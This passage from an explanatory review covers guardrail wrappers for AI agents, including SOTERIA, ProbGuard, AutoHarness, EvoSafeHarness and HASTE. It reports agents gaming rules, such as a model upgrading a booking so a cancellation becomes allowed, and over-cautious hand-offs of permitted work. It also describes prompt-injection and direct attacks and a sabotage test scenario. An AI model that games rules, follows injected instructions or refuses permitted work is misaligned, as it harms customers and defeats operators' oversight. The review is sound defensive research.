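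Even when a permitted route exists, the agent may need help finding it. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which a required safety check had temporarily failed. They compared a gate that only blocked actions with one that also guided the agent towards an acceptable alternative, keeping the tools the same. Guidance raised the safe completion rate from 25.7% to 63.6% for GPT-4o mini and from 77.8% to 100% for DeepSeek Flash. Each figure comes from about 35 runs, and the benefit was smaller for the other two models.

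### Soteria: a verified plan to return to

He and colleagues designed SOTERIA to plan a permitted sequence of actions before the agent acts. The rules come from the hand-checked specifications described earlier. Each tool also has a *contract*, which specifies what must be true before a call and what is guaranteed to be true after it. For common procedures such as cancellations and refunds, SOTERIA has a library of verified sub-plans, which a language model combines into a plan for the customer's request.

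The plan is a flowchart whose branches depend on what the tools return. A program called Dafny checks that every call satisfies its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every path obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one.

The agent can still depart from the plan, so a monitor checks each call as it comes. Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123:

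1. The agent looks up the reservation, and the monitor allows it.
2. The agent tries to cancel without checking whether the customer has flown any part of the trip. The monitor blocks the call and names the missing check.
3. The wrapper shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan, which include that check.
4. The agent runs the check, which finds that the customer hasn't flown.
5. The agent tries to cancel again, and the monitor allows it.

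The plan also covers duties that a gate can't enforce by blocking. For example, one rule in the tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. SOTERIA checks that every successful path in the plan includes this step. At the end of the task, it checks again for any duties the agent hasn't carried out.

The researchers compared SOTERIA with four alternatives, including AgentSpec and the same models without guardrails. On 207 tasks with four models, SOTERIA broke none of the formal rules. The table shows safe success rates in percent for two of the three benchmarks.

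| Model | Airline: no guardrail | Airline: AgentSpec | Airline: SOTERIA | Shop: no guardrail | Shop: AgentSpec | Shop: SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 37.7 | 90.4 |

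These results differ sharply from those of Sah and colleagues. When He and colleagues added the monitor to an agent that already had a verified plan, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on the airline tasks stayed at 62%, but its safe success rate rose from 38% to 62%. Under the earlier formula, we would expect this if the agent recovered from nearly every block.

The tests don't show how much of this recovery is due to the plan, because the researchers never tried SOTERIA's monitor without one. Part of SOTERIA's gain came from the plan telling the agent when to act, which helps even when nothing is blocked. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 was often too cautious on the shop tasks. It looked up everything it needed, then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the change. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% under SOTERIA.

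The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. A repeat used GPT-5.4-mini, five runs and a limit of three plan revisions. On the airline tasks, SOTERIA's safe success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's averaged 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

On the third benchmark, Toolathlon, which consists of long file and document tasks, enforcement raised the safe success rate but still reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a third. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% safely. With SOTERIA, it completed 18.6%, all of them safely.

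SOTERIA is also expensive in conversations because it makes a new plan each time the customer writes. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents on average, versus 3.1 cents without guardrails. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, SOTERIA was cheaper than an unguarded agent with all four models. Writing and checking the specifications took a few hours per benchmark.

### ProbGuard: a warning before the block

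Recovery is easier if the agent changes course before it reaches a forbidden action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule later. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen is allowed but makes a breach more likely.

ProbGuard describes each moment by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts led to another in earlier runs. These counts give a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. If $P(s' \mid s)$ is the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the chance $u(s)$ of eventually becoming unsafe satisfies

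$$u(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,u(s'),$$

with $u = 1$ for unsafe states and $u = 0$ for states from which nothing can go wrong.

Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it has an 80% chance of returning to turn the stove off, a 10% chance of staying away within the limit, and a 10% chance of exceeding it. The probability $u$ that it eventually exceeds the limit satisfies $u = 0.1 + 0.1u$, so $u \approx 0.11$, and the chance of staying safe is about 89%. If the designers have set a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard intervenes.

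The exoskeleton can intervene by stopping the task or by adding a warning to the model's prompt containing the rule at risk and the evidence. The researchers tested both methods with GPT-4o-mini in simulated household tasks.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
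| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% relative to the unmonitored agent. With warnings, the agent completed 47.7% of tasks, down from 59.4%. The paper's figure of 80.4% for task completion is the first rate as a share of the second.

At the same threshold, the agent completed far more tasks when it was warned than when it was stopped, but it also behaved unsafely more often. The figures for unmonitored runs add up to 100%, which suggests that every run was either unsafe or completed, and none was both. If so, 38% of runs with warnings were neither unsafe nor completed, because the agent avoided many hazards without finding a safe way to finish.

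The warning is only a soft constraint, because the model can ignore it. The estimate may also be wrong. The researchers used 30 earlier runs per task, but by their own analysis, the weaker of two statistical guarantees requires at least 185. In separate tests with a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, a threshold of 30% caused no false alarms, but a threshold of 50% caused them in 75% of safe drives. An airline could use such warnings to remind the agent early on about a missing confirmation, but it would still need the gate.

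### Refuse, revise, substitute or ask

The best response to a block depends on what is missing. For the airline, the main cases might be these:

| Why the gate blocked the call | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent skipped a step that it can still take, such as the identity check. | Name the step and let the agent revise its plan. |
| The customer hasn't agreed to the change. | Ask the customer. |
| An argument is wrong, and only one value is allowed. | Substitute that value if it doesn't alter anything the customer agreed to. |
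| The policy forbids the outcome, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. | Refuse and explain. |
| The rule is unclear or fits the case badly, or the agent keeps failing. | Ask an employee. |

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) has the agent decide whether to refuse or revise after a block. The agent should call no tool if the user's request is harmful or no revision could make the action safe. If it picked the wrong tool or unsafe arguments, it should propose a new call, which the guardrail also checks.

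Letting an agent revise a blocked action has its own risk, because the agent may satisfy the wording of a rule by changing the facts the rule depends on. In the cancellation case at the start of this section, GPT-5.4-mini also upgraded one of the reservations to business class, which the policy lets customers cancel, and then cancelled it. A gate that checked only the cabin class at the moment of cancellation would have allowed this. An error message that named the cabin class as the problem might even have prompted the upgrade.

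Replacing a blocked call with a permitted one avoids making the model guess again. Agent-C replaces repeatedly blocked calls with a harmless one, but that doesn't advance the task. Sankar and colleagues instead searched for a small edit that would make the blocked call legal and still do what the user wanted. Of the 1,613 calls that broke a rule, 252 did so because of an argument's value, and the search found a provably legal edit for 88 of these, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the edits sent a refund to the original payment method.

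The researchers ran this search on recorded conversations, so no agent received the edits. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own, and it completed the task in 16 of those, compared with 7 of the other 66. This doesn't prove that supplying the edits would have helped, since the agents that found them may have been doing better overall. A customer may also not want a legal edit. Someone who agreed to a refund on a gift card hasn't agreed to one on a credit card, so the gate would need a new "yes" before allowing the edited refund.

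Asking an employee is the slowest response, so the airline needs a rule for when to stop retrying. Suppose another attempt costs $c_r$, including the customer's time, and succeeds with probability $p$, while an employee costs $c_h$. Trying once more before calling the employee costs $c_r + (1-p)\,c_h$ on average, which is less than $c_h$ only if

$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_h}.$$

If an attempt costs 20 cents and calling an employee costs $4, another attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of success. The verifier's reasons can help estimate this chance. In the 28 episodes in which Sah and colleagues saw three rejections in one turn, the reason was the same all three times, and only one of those episodes succeeded. An airline could therefore call an employee once a reason is repeated.

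Existing systems mostly use fixed limits on retries or blocks. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), if a call still breaks a rule after the last retry, it stays blocked, and a person receives an alert with the full history of the conversation and the guardrail's feedback. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the coding agent usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

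Another attempt by the agent won't help the customer stuck in traffic, who can't send the missing "yes" because their phone is dead. An employee could accept the customer's message as permission and book the 19:30 flight, if the gate allows employees to override it and someone sees the alert before the 17:10 flight leaves.

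## Code wrappers written by AI, and whether they transfer

People designed the gates described so far, even where a language model drafted some of the rules. AI can also write a wrapper's code, test it and fix its mistakes. This would save an airline programming work, but the airline would need to know whether the code would still work after a change of model, tools or policy.

### AutoHarness: learning which moves are legal

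In a recent chess competition between language models, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the same model write code to prevent such moves, in chess and many other games. The code has two functions. `is_legal_action` judges whether a move is legal in a given position, and `propose_action` suggests a legal move. The model improves them in a loop:

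1. The code plays ten copies of the game until it makes an illegal move, crashes or reaches 1,000 steps.
2. A critic collects up to five failed steps and combines their error messages.
3. The model reads the code and the errors, then writes a new version. If `is_legal_action` had approved the illegal move, the model rewrites both functions. If it had rejected the move, only `propose_action` needs fixing.
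4. The search picks a version to improve next, and the loop starts again.

The search keeps every version, and step 4 chooses between them using *Thompson sampling*. Each version has an uncertain estimate of how promising it is, based on its share of legal moves. The search draws a random value from each estimate and picks the version with the highest draw. A version with 95% legal moves is usually picked, but one with 80% sometimes is, so the search can return to another approach if the leading one stops improving. The loop ends when all of a version's moves are legal or time runs out.

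In a match, the language model chooses the move and the code checks it. If the code rejects the move, the model receives a warning and tries again. This is rejection sampling, which also appeared as an alternative to masking, but here the test for a valid output is itself learned from errors. Let $p_M(a \mid s)$ be the chance that the model proposes move $a$ in position $s$, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the checker accepts the move and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's attempts were independent, the chance of playing $a$ would be

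$$q(a \mid s) = \frac{p_M(a \mid s)\,c(s,a)}{\sum_b p_M(b \mid s)\,c(s,b)}.$$

The warning changes the prompt, so real play follows this formula only roughly. Under the formula, an illegal move that the checker accepts becomes at least as likely as it was without the wrapper, because the denominator is at most 1.

### New positions and new rules

The researchers tried this on 145 text games for one or two players, including chess, Sudoku and blackjack. They first removed any list of available moves from the games' messages, so the code couldn't copy it. In new test runs with ten random seeds per game, the code made no illegal moves. On the 32 games they later used for matches, the loop took 14.5 rounds on average. It took fewer than ten rounds for 19 of these games, but 64 rounds for chess.

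With its wrapper, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. It won 56.3% of all matches and lost 38.2%. On 16 one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.673 for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no wrapper, so the smaller model may have won some matches only because its opponent broke the rules.

The perfect record on legal moves didn't fully carry over to these games. In 7 of the 16 one-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash still made some illegal moves with its wrapper. The worst case was a sliding-tile puzzle, where 96.6% of its moves were legal, up from 84.7% without the wrapper. In the earlier test runs, the code apparently chose the moves itself, so its checker may never have been tested on some of the odd moves that a language model proposes.

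Each game and each variant of a game also got its own wrapper. The results show transfer to new positions under the same rules, which a checker needs to be useful at all, but not to new rules. Much of an airline agent's work is free conversation, and the researchers left out nine games played that way, such as Mafia, because those games have no fixed set of legal moves.

The team also had the model write programs that play without any language model. On the one-player games, these earned a higher average reward than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting (0.870 against 0.844). The published program for Minesweeper shows how a new rule could cause errors. It assumes that the board has ten mines, so its risk estimates would be wrong on a larger board with more mines.

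The loop also depends on the game reporting every illegal move. A similar loop could learn the airline's rule about payment cards, which the booking tool enforces with an error message. It would never learn the baggage and confirmation rules, because breaking them produces no error.

### EvoSafeHarness: a search with attacks in it

To learn such rules, the search needs tests designed to expose violations. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of tests: ordinary tasks; *direct attacks*, in which the user asks for something harmful; and *indirect attacks*, in which a third party hides an instruction in data that the agent reads.

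The search can change both the instructions and the code. The instructions tell the agent's model, and any guard models, how to judge things like whom to trust. The code runs before and after each tool call and can rewrite the call, refuse it or keep records for later checks. A designer model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, writes both parts and may restructure them completely. It starts with a description of the agent's tools and security requirements, plus principles taken from two earlier wrappers, CaMeL and DRIFT. DRIFT plans a task in advance and has a validator judge any departure from the plan.

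The search ranks wrappers by utility minus attack success rate, so a wrapper that refuses everything scores zero. To save tokens, the search tests each wrapper on three tasks, then twelve, then all thirty, and drops it early only if it is clearly worse than no wrapper. In 22 replayed searches, this schedule used 43.6% fewer tokens than the original one and always selected the same wrapper as full testing.

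### Rules that only fit the tests

A search like this can *overfit*, meaning that it finds a wrapper that scores well on its own tests and worse on anything else. This can happen by luck alone. Suppose 20 wrappers would each complete 80% of tasks in the long run, and the search tests each on 30 tasks. The standard error of each result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 7.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

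If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will be about 14 points too high on average, although no wrapper is really better than the others.

The designer can also write rules that depend on details of the tests. If every unauthorised change in the airline's tests involved booking K7M2QP, a rule that blocked changes to that booking would get a perfect security score but wouldn't protect any other booking.

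EvoSafeHarness therefore has a second model critique each wrapper before it is tested. The critic reads the wrapper and the description of the domain, but not the test tasks or earlier results. It looks for the easiest way around each rule, such as renaming a file or using an equivalent tool. If a small change like this would defeat the rule, the designer has to revise it.

Li, Ma and colleagues repeated the search without the critic in three domains, using Kimi-K2.5 as the agent's model. The table shows scores on the tests used in the search and on held-out tests. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the useful comparison is between wrappers on the same set.

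| Domain | Search tests: with critic | Search tests: without | Held-out tests: with critic | Held-out tests: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecom | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Files | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

Without the critic, the wrappers did as well or better on the search tests but scored an average of 19.5 points lower on the held-out tests. A separate model then counted rules that depended on particular names, and found five in the wrappers written without the critic and two in those written with it. One telecom rule protected personal data only if the agent used one of two named tools, so it would not have covered another tool with the same function.

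This is good evidence that the critic helps, but it doesn't fully explain how. Neither finance wrapper had any rules tied to particular names, yet their held-out scores differed by 18.6 points. Each entry in the table comes from only one search, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

In the files domain, the designer identified without a critic that its leading wrapper depended on particular filenames, and it wrote two better versions. These ran more checks, and the search broke ties partly in favor of wrappers that ran fewer, so it selected the weaker wrapper.

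### Fifteen pairs of models and domains

The main test used DTap, the attack benchmark that Sankar and colleagues also used. Li, Ma and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the 15 pairings of five models with three domains, then tested each wrapper on 100 held-out tasks. For comparison, they adapted CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent to the benchmark once each and used them unchanged for every pairing. The table shows averages in percent.

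| Wrapper | Utility | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 50.9 | 40.4 |
| CaMeL | 69.7 | 44.3 | 31.1 |
| DRIFT | 77.1 | 49.3 | 35.2 |
| Progent | 56.4 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

EvoSafeHarness cut the success rate of direct attacks from 50.9% to 12.6% and of indirect attacks from 40.4% to 7.4%, while utility fell by 3.3 points. Progent stopped about as many attacks but lowered utility by 26.7 points. Across all 15 pairs, the new wrappers stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded without a wrapper and let through 11 that had failed without one.

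The comparison is uneven. CaMeL guards against instructions hidden in data and trusts the user, so it was never meant to stop most direct attacks. EvoSafeHarness also had 60 practice tasks from each domain, while nobody tuned the other wrappers for these domains. The table therefore shows the value of fitting a wrapper to its setting, but not whether an AI does this better than a human expert would with the same practice tasks.

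The results were also uneven. With DeepSeek V4-Flash in the files domain, 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded, down from 94.3%. A check on the action alone can't catch many of the remaining failures in finance and telecom, because the operation was within the agent's task, such as sending a message to the right person, and the harm was in what the message said.

The choice of designer model affected safety more than usefulness. Across four designer models tried with Kimi-K2.5, average utility stayed between 83% and 87%, but the attack success rate ranged from 5.2% to 17.6%.

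### Why one wrapper doesn't suit every model

A strict wrapper is worth more around a weak model than around a strong one. Let $U$ be a model's utility without a wrapper and $A$ its attack success rate. If a wrapper stops a share $b$ of the successful attacks and a share $o$ of the tasks that the agent would have completed, its score changes by

$$b A - o U.$$

The gain can never exceed $A$, so if few attacks succeed anyway, even a small amount of over-blocking makes the score worse.

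Progent is an example. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only about 5% of attacks succeeded without a wrapper. Progent reduced this to about 1.5%, but utility fell from 84.5% to 56.7%, so the overall score dropped by about 24 points. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, Progent cut successful attacks from about 71% to 12%. Utility fell even further, from 91.1% to 54.4%, yet the overall score rose by about 22 points. The overall score weights utility and security equally. An airline that considers one unauthorised refund worse than ten unfinished tasks might still prefer to use Progent with either model.

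The model also affects which kinds of check work. Any guard model inside an EvoSafeHarness wrapper is a copy of the agent's own model, so it tends to miss the same hidden instructions the agent misses. Only two of the fifteen wrappers had a guard that looked for suspicious text, and both protected Sonnet 4.6, which resisted such instructions best. The other wrappers relied on comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. In one finance test, hidden text changed an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell them. The wrapper never detected the text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

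Domains need different rules because different facts make an action harmful in each. All five finance wrappers kept a record of trades, since a purchase and a sale can each be acceptable alone but illegal together. All five telecom wrappers checked whether each call concerned the customer the agent was serving. An airline would need a similar customer check for bookings, but not a record of trades.

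A search can also remove rules. In one telecom wrapper, a paragraph of general safety instructions stopped no attack that the code didn't already stop and lowered utility by 10 points, so the search deleted it. This fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that sterner prompts make models refuse more requests of every kind.

### HASTE: learning from a few examples

EvoSafeHarness needs a set of example attacks, but a new kind of attack often becomes public through a single report or a few examples. *HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to write a wrapper from this little evidence. One model summarises how the attack works. In each of five rounds, a second model writes a safety specification, a third invents new attacks and harmless tasks as tests, and a fourth revises the wrapper to meet the specification. The fourth model doesn't see the tests, so it can't write rules to fit them. A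 judge model then evaluates the wrapper, and its comments guide the next round.

HASTE has two versions. The *blind* version starts with only a research paper about the attack. The *seen* version also gets 16 real attack cases and, if the benchmark includes them, 16 tasks that the agent can complete safely. The researchers tested both versions on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of risky request, and on STAC, in which a series of innocent-looking tool calls has a harmful result. They compared HASTE with the search method from *Meta-Harness*, which got the same 16 attack cases. Safe success is the share of safely completable tasks that the agent completed safely. All figures are average percentages.

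| Wrapper | Agent-SafetyBench: unsafe behaviour | Agent-SafetyBench: safe success | STAC: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 44.5 | 65.0 |
| HASTE, blind | 35.8 | 49.8 | 29.1 |
| *Meta-Harness* search | 32.0 | 49.9 | 16.3 |
| HASTE, seen | 28.5 | 58.4 | 15.8 |

Sixteen examples were enough to make a large difference, and safe success rose as well. But results varied widely between runs: on STAC with Qwen3-8B, the seen version averaged 28.5% over only three runs, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points. The small gap between HASTE and *Meta-Harness* on STAC therefore doesn't show that either is better. An airline that ran such a search once could get a much worse wrapper than average, so it should run several searches and test each wrapper.

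The judges add more uncertainty. Pairs of judge models agreed on 69% to 84% of safety verdicts in a sample of Agent-SafetyBench cases. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with other judges, the seen version still did best on both benchmarks.

Inventing new tests in every round was essential. When the blind version reused its first set of tests with Qwen3-8B, 53.7% of runs were unsafe, almost the same as the 54.0% without a wrapper. With new tests each round, 26.0% were unsafe.

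Some of the rules HASTE wrote resemble the airline's identity check. In one test, a user who claimed to own a building asked the agent to turn off all its alarms. Without HASTE's wrapper, the agent did so. With it, the agent first looked up the user's authority, found that they had none, and stopped.

However, similar rules can differ in strength. One published example requires the agent to read something before it changes anything, but any read will do. An airline agent could satisfy this rule by searching for flights and then changing a booking without checking who the customer was. A stricter example requires new evidence after each user message, and the evidence must match the person or object the action affects. An airline would need to read the generated code to know which version it had.

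### Moving a wrapper to another model

Suppliers often replace their models, so an airline would want to keep its wrapper when it moves to a new model. Xiong and colleagues tested whether wrappers transfer by writing one for each of four models and trying all four wrappers on every model. The table shows the percentage of unsafe runs on a 300-task sample of Agent-SafetyBench.

| Wrapper written for | Used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Used on Qwen3-8B | Used on Phi-4-mini | Used on GPT-5.4-mini |
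|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.3 | 34.3 | 48.2 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.0 | 32.6 | 44.8 | 24.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18.1 | 38.8 | 44.2 | 19.0 |
| No wrapper | 45.0 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 35.1 |

Every borrowed wrapper was better than none. Averaged over the four models, unsafe behaviour fell from 49.0% without a wrapper to 32.1% with a borrowed one and 25.9% with the model's own, so borrowed wrappers achieved about three-quarters of the reduction. The average safe success rate was almost the same with borrowed wrappers (56.3%) as with the models' own (57.3%).

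This weakens the argument that every model needs its own wrapper, at least for models of similar strength. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better with two of the borrowed wrappers than with its own. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four, gained most from its own wrapper, which fits the EvoSafeHarness finding that weak models need different protection. But every swap stayed within one benchmark, so these results don't show what happens when both the model and the tasks change.

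Most other evidence about moving wrappers between models is about how well they help agents finish tasks, not whether they enforce rules. The gains are usually small. *SelfSearch* (2026) moved wrappers between OpenAI and DeepSeek models in both directions, and success on programming tasks rose by 1.6 to 4.2 points. *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved wrappers from Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Its own wrapper raised Haiku's success rate from 30.0% to 35.6%, while one from the *Meta-Harness* search raised it only to 30.2%.

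Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, searched for wrappers that were accurate, safe and cheap to run. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the search, then ran the wrappers unchanged on 12 models and compared them with ten other methods. Each method was scored on accuracy and safety combined, with a penalty for long outputs, and the *MoMHa* wrappers scored highest on eight models. Three of the other four were models that reason at length before answering, and on one of these, o4-mini, the wrapper did worse than a simple prompt to think step by step. Reasoning models write a lot with any wrapper, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the wrapper failed to keep them safe.

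In the same study, a version of AutoHarness came last on both sets of tasks, which included classifying text, solving maths problems and writing database queries. This is weak evidence against AutoHarness, because its competitors built that version and most of these tasks have no equivalent of an illegal move. But the result does show that success in games doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

### Moving a wrapper to other tasks

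Wrappers usually transfer less well to new tasks than to new models. Human designers can overfit to a benchmark too, as *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Progent did so well, require the agent to change its plan after reading new information. A wrapper can therefore look safe and useful on it just by holding the agent to its first plan.

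AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and the agent has to change its plan in every one. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so a wrapper that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools to choose from.

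Li, Ma and colleagues took the EvoSafeHarness wrappers they had developed on AgentDojo and ran them unchanged on AgentDyn. The table shows percentages averaged over three models.

| Wrapper | Utility: AgentDojo | Utility: AgentDyn | Attacks that succeeded: AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded: AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 73.3 | 27.4 | 12.8 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 82.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
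| DRIFT | 74.6 | 38.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Progent | 75.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CaMeL | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn because it writes its plan before it reads any data. Progent had trouble choosing permissions among so many tools, and its mistakes built up until it blocked almost every useful tool. AgentDyn's own tests with GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with utility of 53.3% without a wrapper, 30.0% with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and zero with CaMeL.

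The EvoSafeHarness wrappers kept working on new tools and tasks, which is the strongest evidence here that an AI-written wrapper can transfer to new tasks. The attacks were less new, because the search had used the same standard style of attack that AgentDyn uses by default. One of the three models also resisted nearly all of these attacks without a wrapper. In a separate test on Agent-SafetyBench, letting an attacker revise each attack up to 16 times raised the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded from 10.7% to 17.9%.

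The utility scores also depend on what a benchmark counts as success. In one AgentDyn task, the user asked to reorder a shirt. Without a wrapper, the agent put the shirt in the basket and stopped to ask for confirmation, which counted as a failure. With the EvoSafeHarness wrapper, it completed the purchase. This was reasonable, since the user had asked for the shirt. But if the airline's agent changed a flight without asking for confirmation, it would break the confirmation rule. The airline would have to add that rule and test again before using such a wrapper.

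HASTE's wrappers also transferred to a new kind of attack. Across 93 STAC cases, 66.1% of attacks succeeded without a wrapper. With the seen version's wrappers, this fell to 8.2% when they were written for Agent-SafetyBench and 4.7% when they were written for STAC. However, the STAC cases use environments from Agent-SafetyBench, so only the attacks were new.

Wrappers that aim only to improve performance have had mixed results on new tasks. Lee and colleagues found that text-classification wrappers from their search also worked on new datasets. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used the same search method and tested its wrapper on three new datasets. With one attempt per question, the model did slightly better with this wrapper than with the original simple one on two of the datasets. With 64 attempts, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once was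 6 to 11 percentage points lower on all three datasets than with the simple wrapper.

Kim and colleagues found a likely reason in the code. When a dataset had at least 30 possible labels and the labels were short, the wrapper used a prompt that allowed several labels in one answer. This suited a set of legal cases used in the search, where a defendant may face several charges, but not a set of customer questions to a bank, where each question has one correct label. When a customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model gave one label about ordering a card and another about supported countries. Only the second was correct, so the answer counted as wrong. Lee and colleagues had pointed out that people can see this kind of overfitting by reading the code, whereas overfitting in a model's weights is hidden.

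*VERSE* (2026) reports that a wrapper moved between two kinds of programming task can do worse than an empty one. One or two more rounds of search raised it only to about the empty wrapper's level. The tools and notes the AI had developed for finding and fixing failures transferred better than the wrapper. An airline that buys another company's wrapper might therefore benefit more from the method and tests behind it than from the finished code. *MemoHarness* (2026) found that wrappers transferred best when the original tasks were long and relied on tools.

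### Changing a wrapper over time

An airline's wrapper also has to keep working after the airline's own updates. Xiong and colleagues gave HASTE eight types of risk one after another and kept testing each new wrapper on the first type. Protection against that first type generally weakened as they added more, both with the two versions of HASTE and with the *Meta-Harness* search. In a separate test on a mixed sample of risks, the blind version and the *Meta-Harness* search improved over the first few rounds and then got worse, while the seen version levelled off. The researchers attribute the seen version's steadiness to its mix of fixed real cases and newly invented ones. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) recommends testing any automatic search in a similar way, by adding new tasks after the first phase and checking whether the early gains last.

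*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) found cases in which two updates were each safe alone, but the agent behaved unsafely with both. Suppose the airline first lets its agent save notes about customers for later conversations, then lets it skip the identity check when the notes show that the customer passed one recently. Each change might pass its own tests, but with both in place, a stranger who gets a false note into a customer's file could skip the check.

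Some faults appear only when the agent makes several calls at once. In one EvoSafeHarness search, a telecom wrapper limited how many changes the agent could make, but it counted each change only after the call had finished. The agent sent many calls together, and all of them passed the check before the count went up. The designer fixed this by counting each call before it ran. The airline's limit on total credits needs the same precaution.

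## External constraints compared with training the model

The airline rents its model, so it can constrain its agent only from outside. A company that trains its own models can also build rules into the weights, and Anthropic does both with Claude. Each approach has its own advantages, and most arguments for wrappers face a serious objection.

### Rules that people can read and change

Suppose the airline lowers its limit on credits for poor service from $100 to $50. A programmer changes one number in the gate, and the new limit applies to the next tool call. An auditor can read the number, and the airline can keep the gate when it switches to another supplier's model. A limit trained into the weights would be slower and more expensive to change, and much harder to find.

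Training is becoming easier, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten common faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The target models were small, and public benchmarks for these faults already existed, so the agents could measure their progress. An airline would first have to build a benchmark for its own rules, and it would need a model it was allowed to train.

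Wrappers are not always easy to read. An auditor can read a rule written in code, but a guard model applies its rules through its own weights. Even a rule in code can fit an unforeseen case badly. Training can also start from a readable document, but an auditor can learn from it only what the company wants from the model, not what the model will do.

The 2026 post *userland alignment* compares an AI system to the Linux operating system, whose core is called the kernel and whose other programs make up "userland". The weights, which only a few companies can work on, are the kernel, and the harness, which is open to everyone, is userland. The post therefore encourages outside developers to build harnesses that steer models towards good behaviour. It also argues that calling a model "aligned" is a category error, because behaviour depends on the whole system.

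In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude, even though its weights were the same. An airline that renames its agent "Ava" might therefore lose some of the benefit of the model's training. But the researchers also changed how often a model misbehaved by changing only its training, so it makes sense to compare models as well as systems.

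### A separate judge

A wrapper lets one part of the system check what another part does. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, considers this separation essential. Sawaf argues that a company can't govern its model through training and filters that it designs and runs itself, just as a soccer team can't referee its own match. Training also puts the model's standards in the same weights as the behaviour they are supposed to restrain, so if the model drifts, its standards can drift too.

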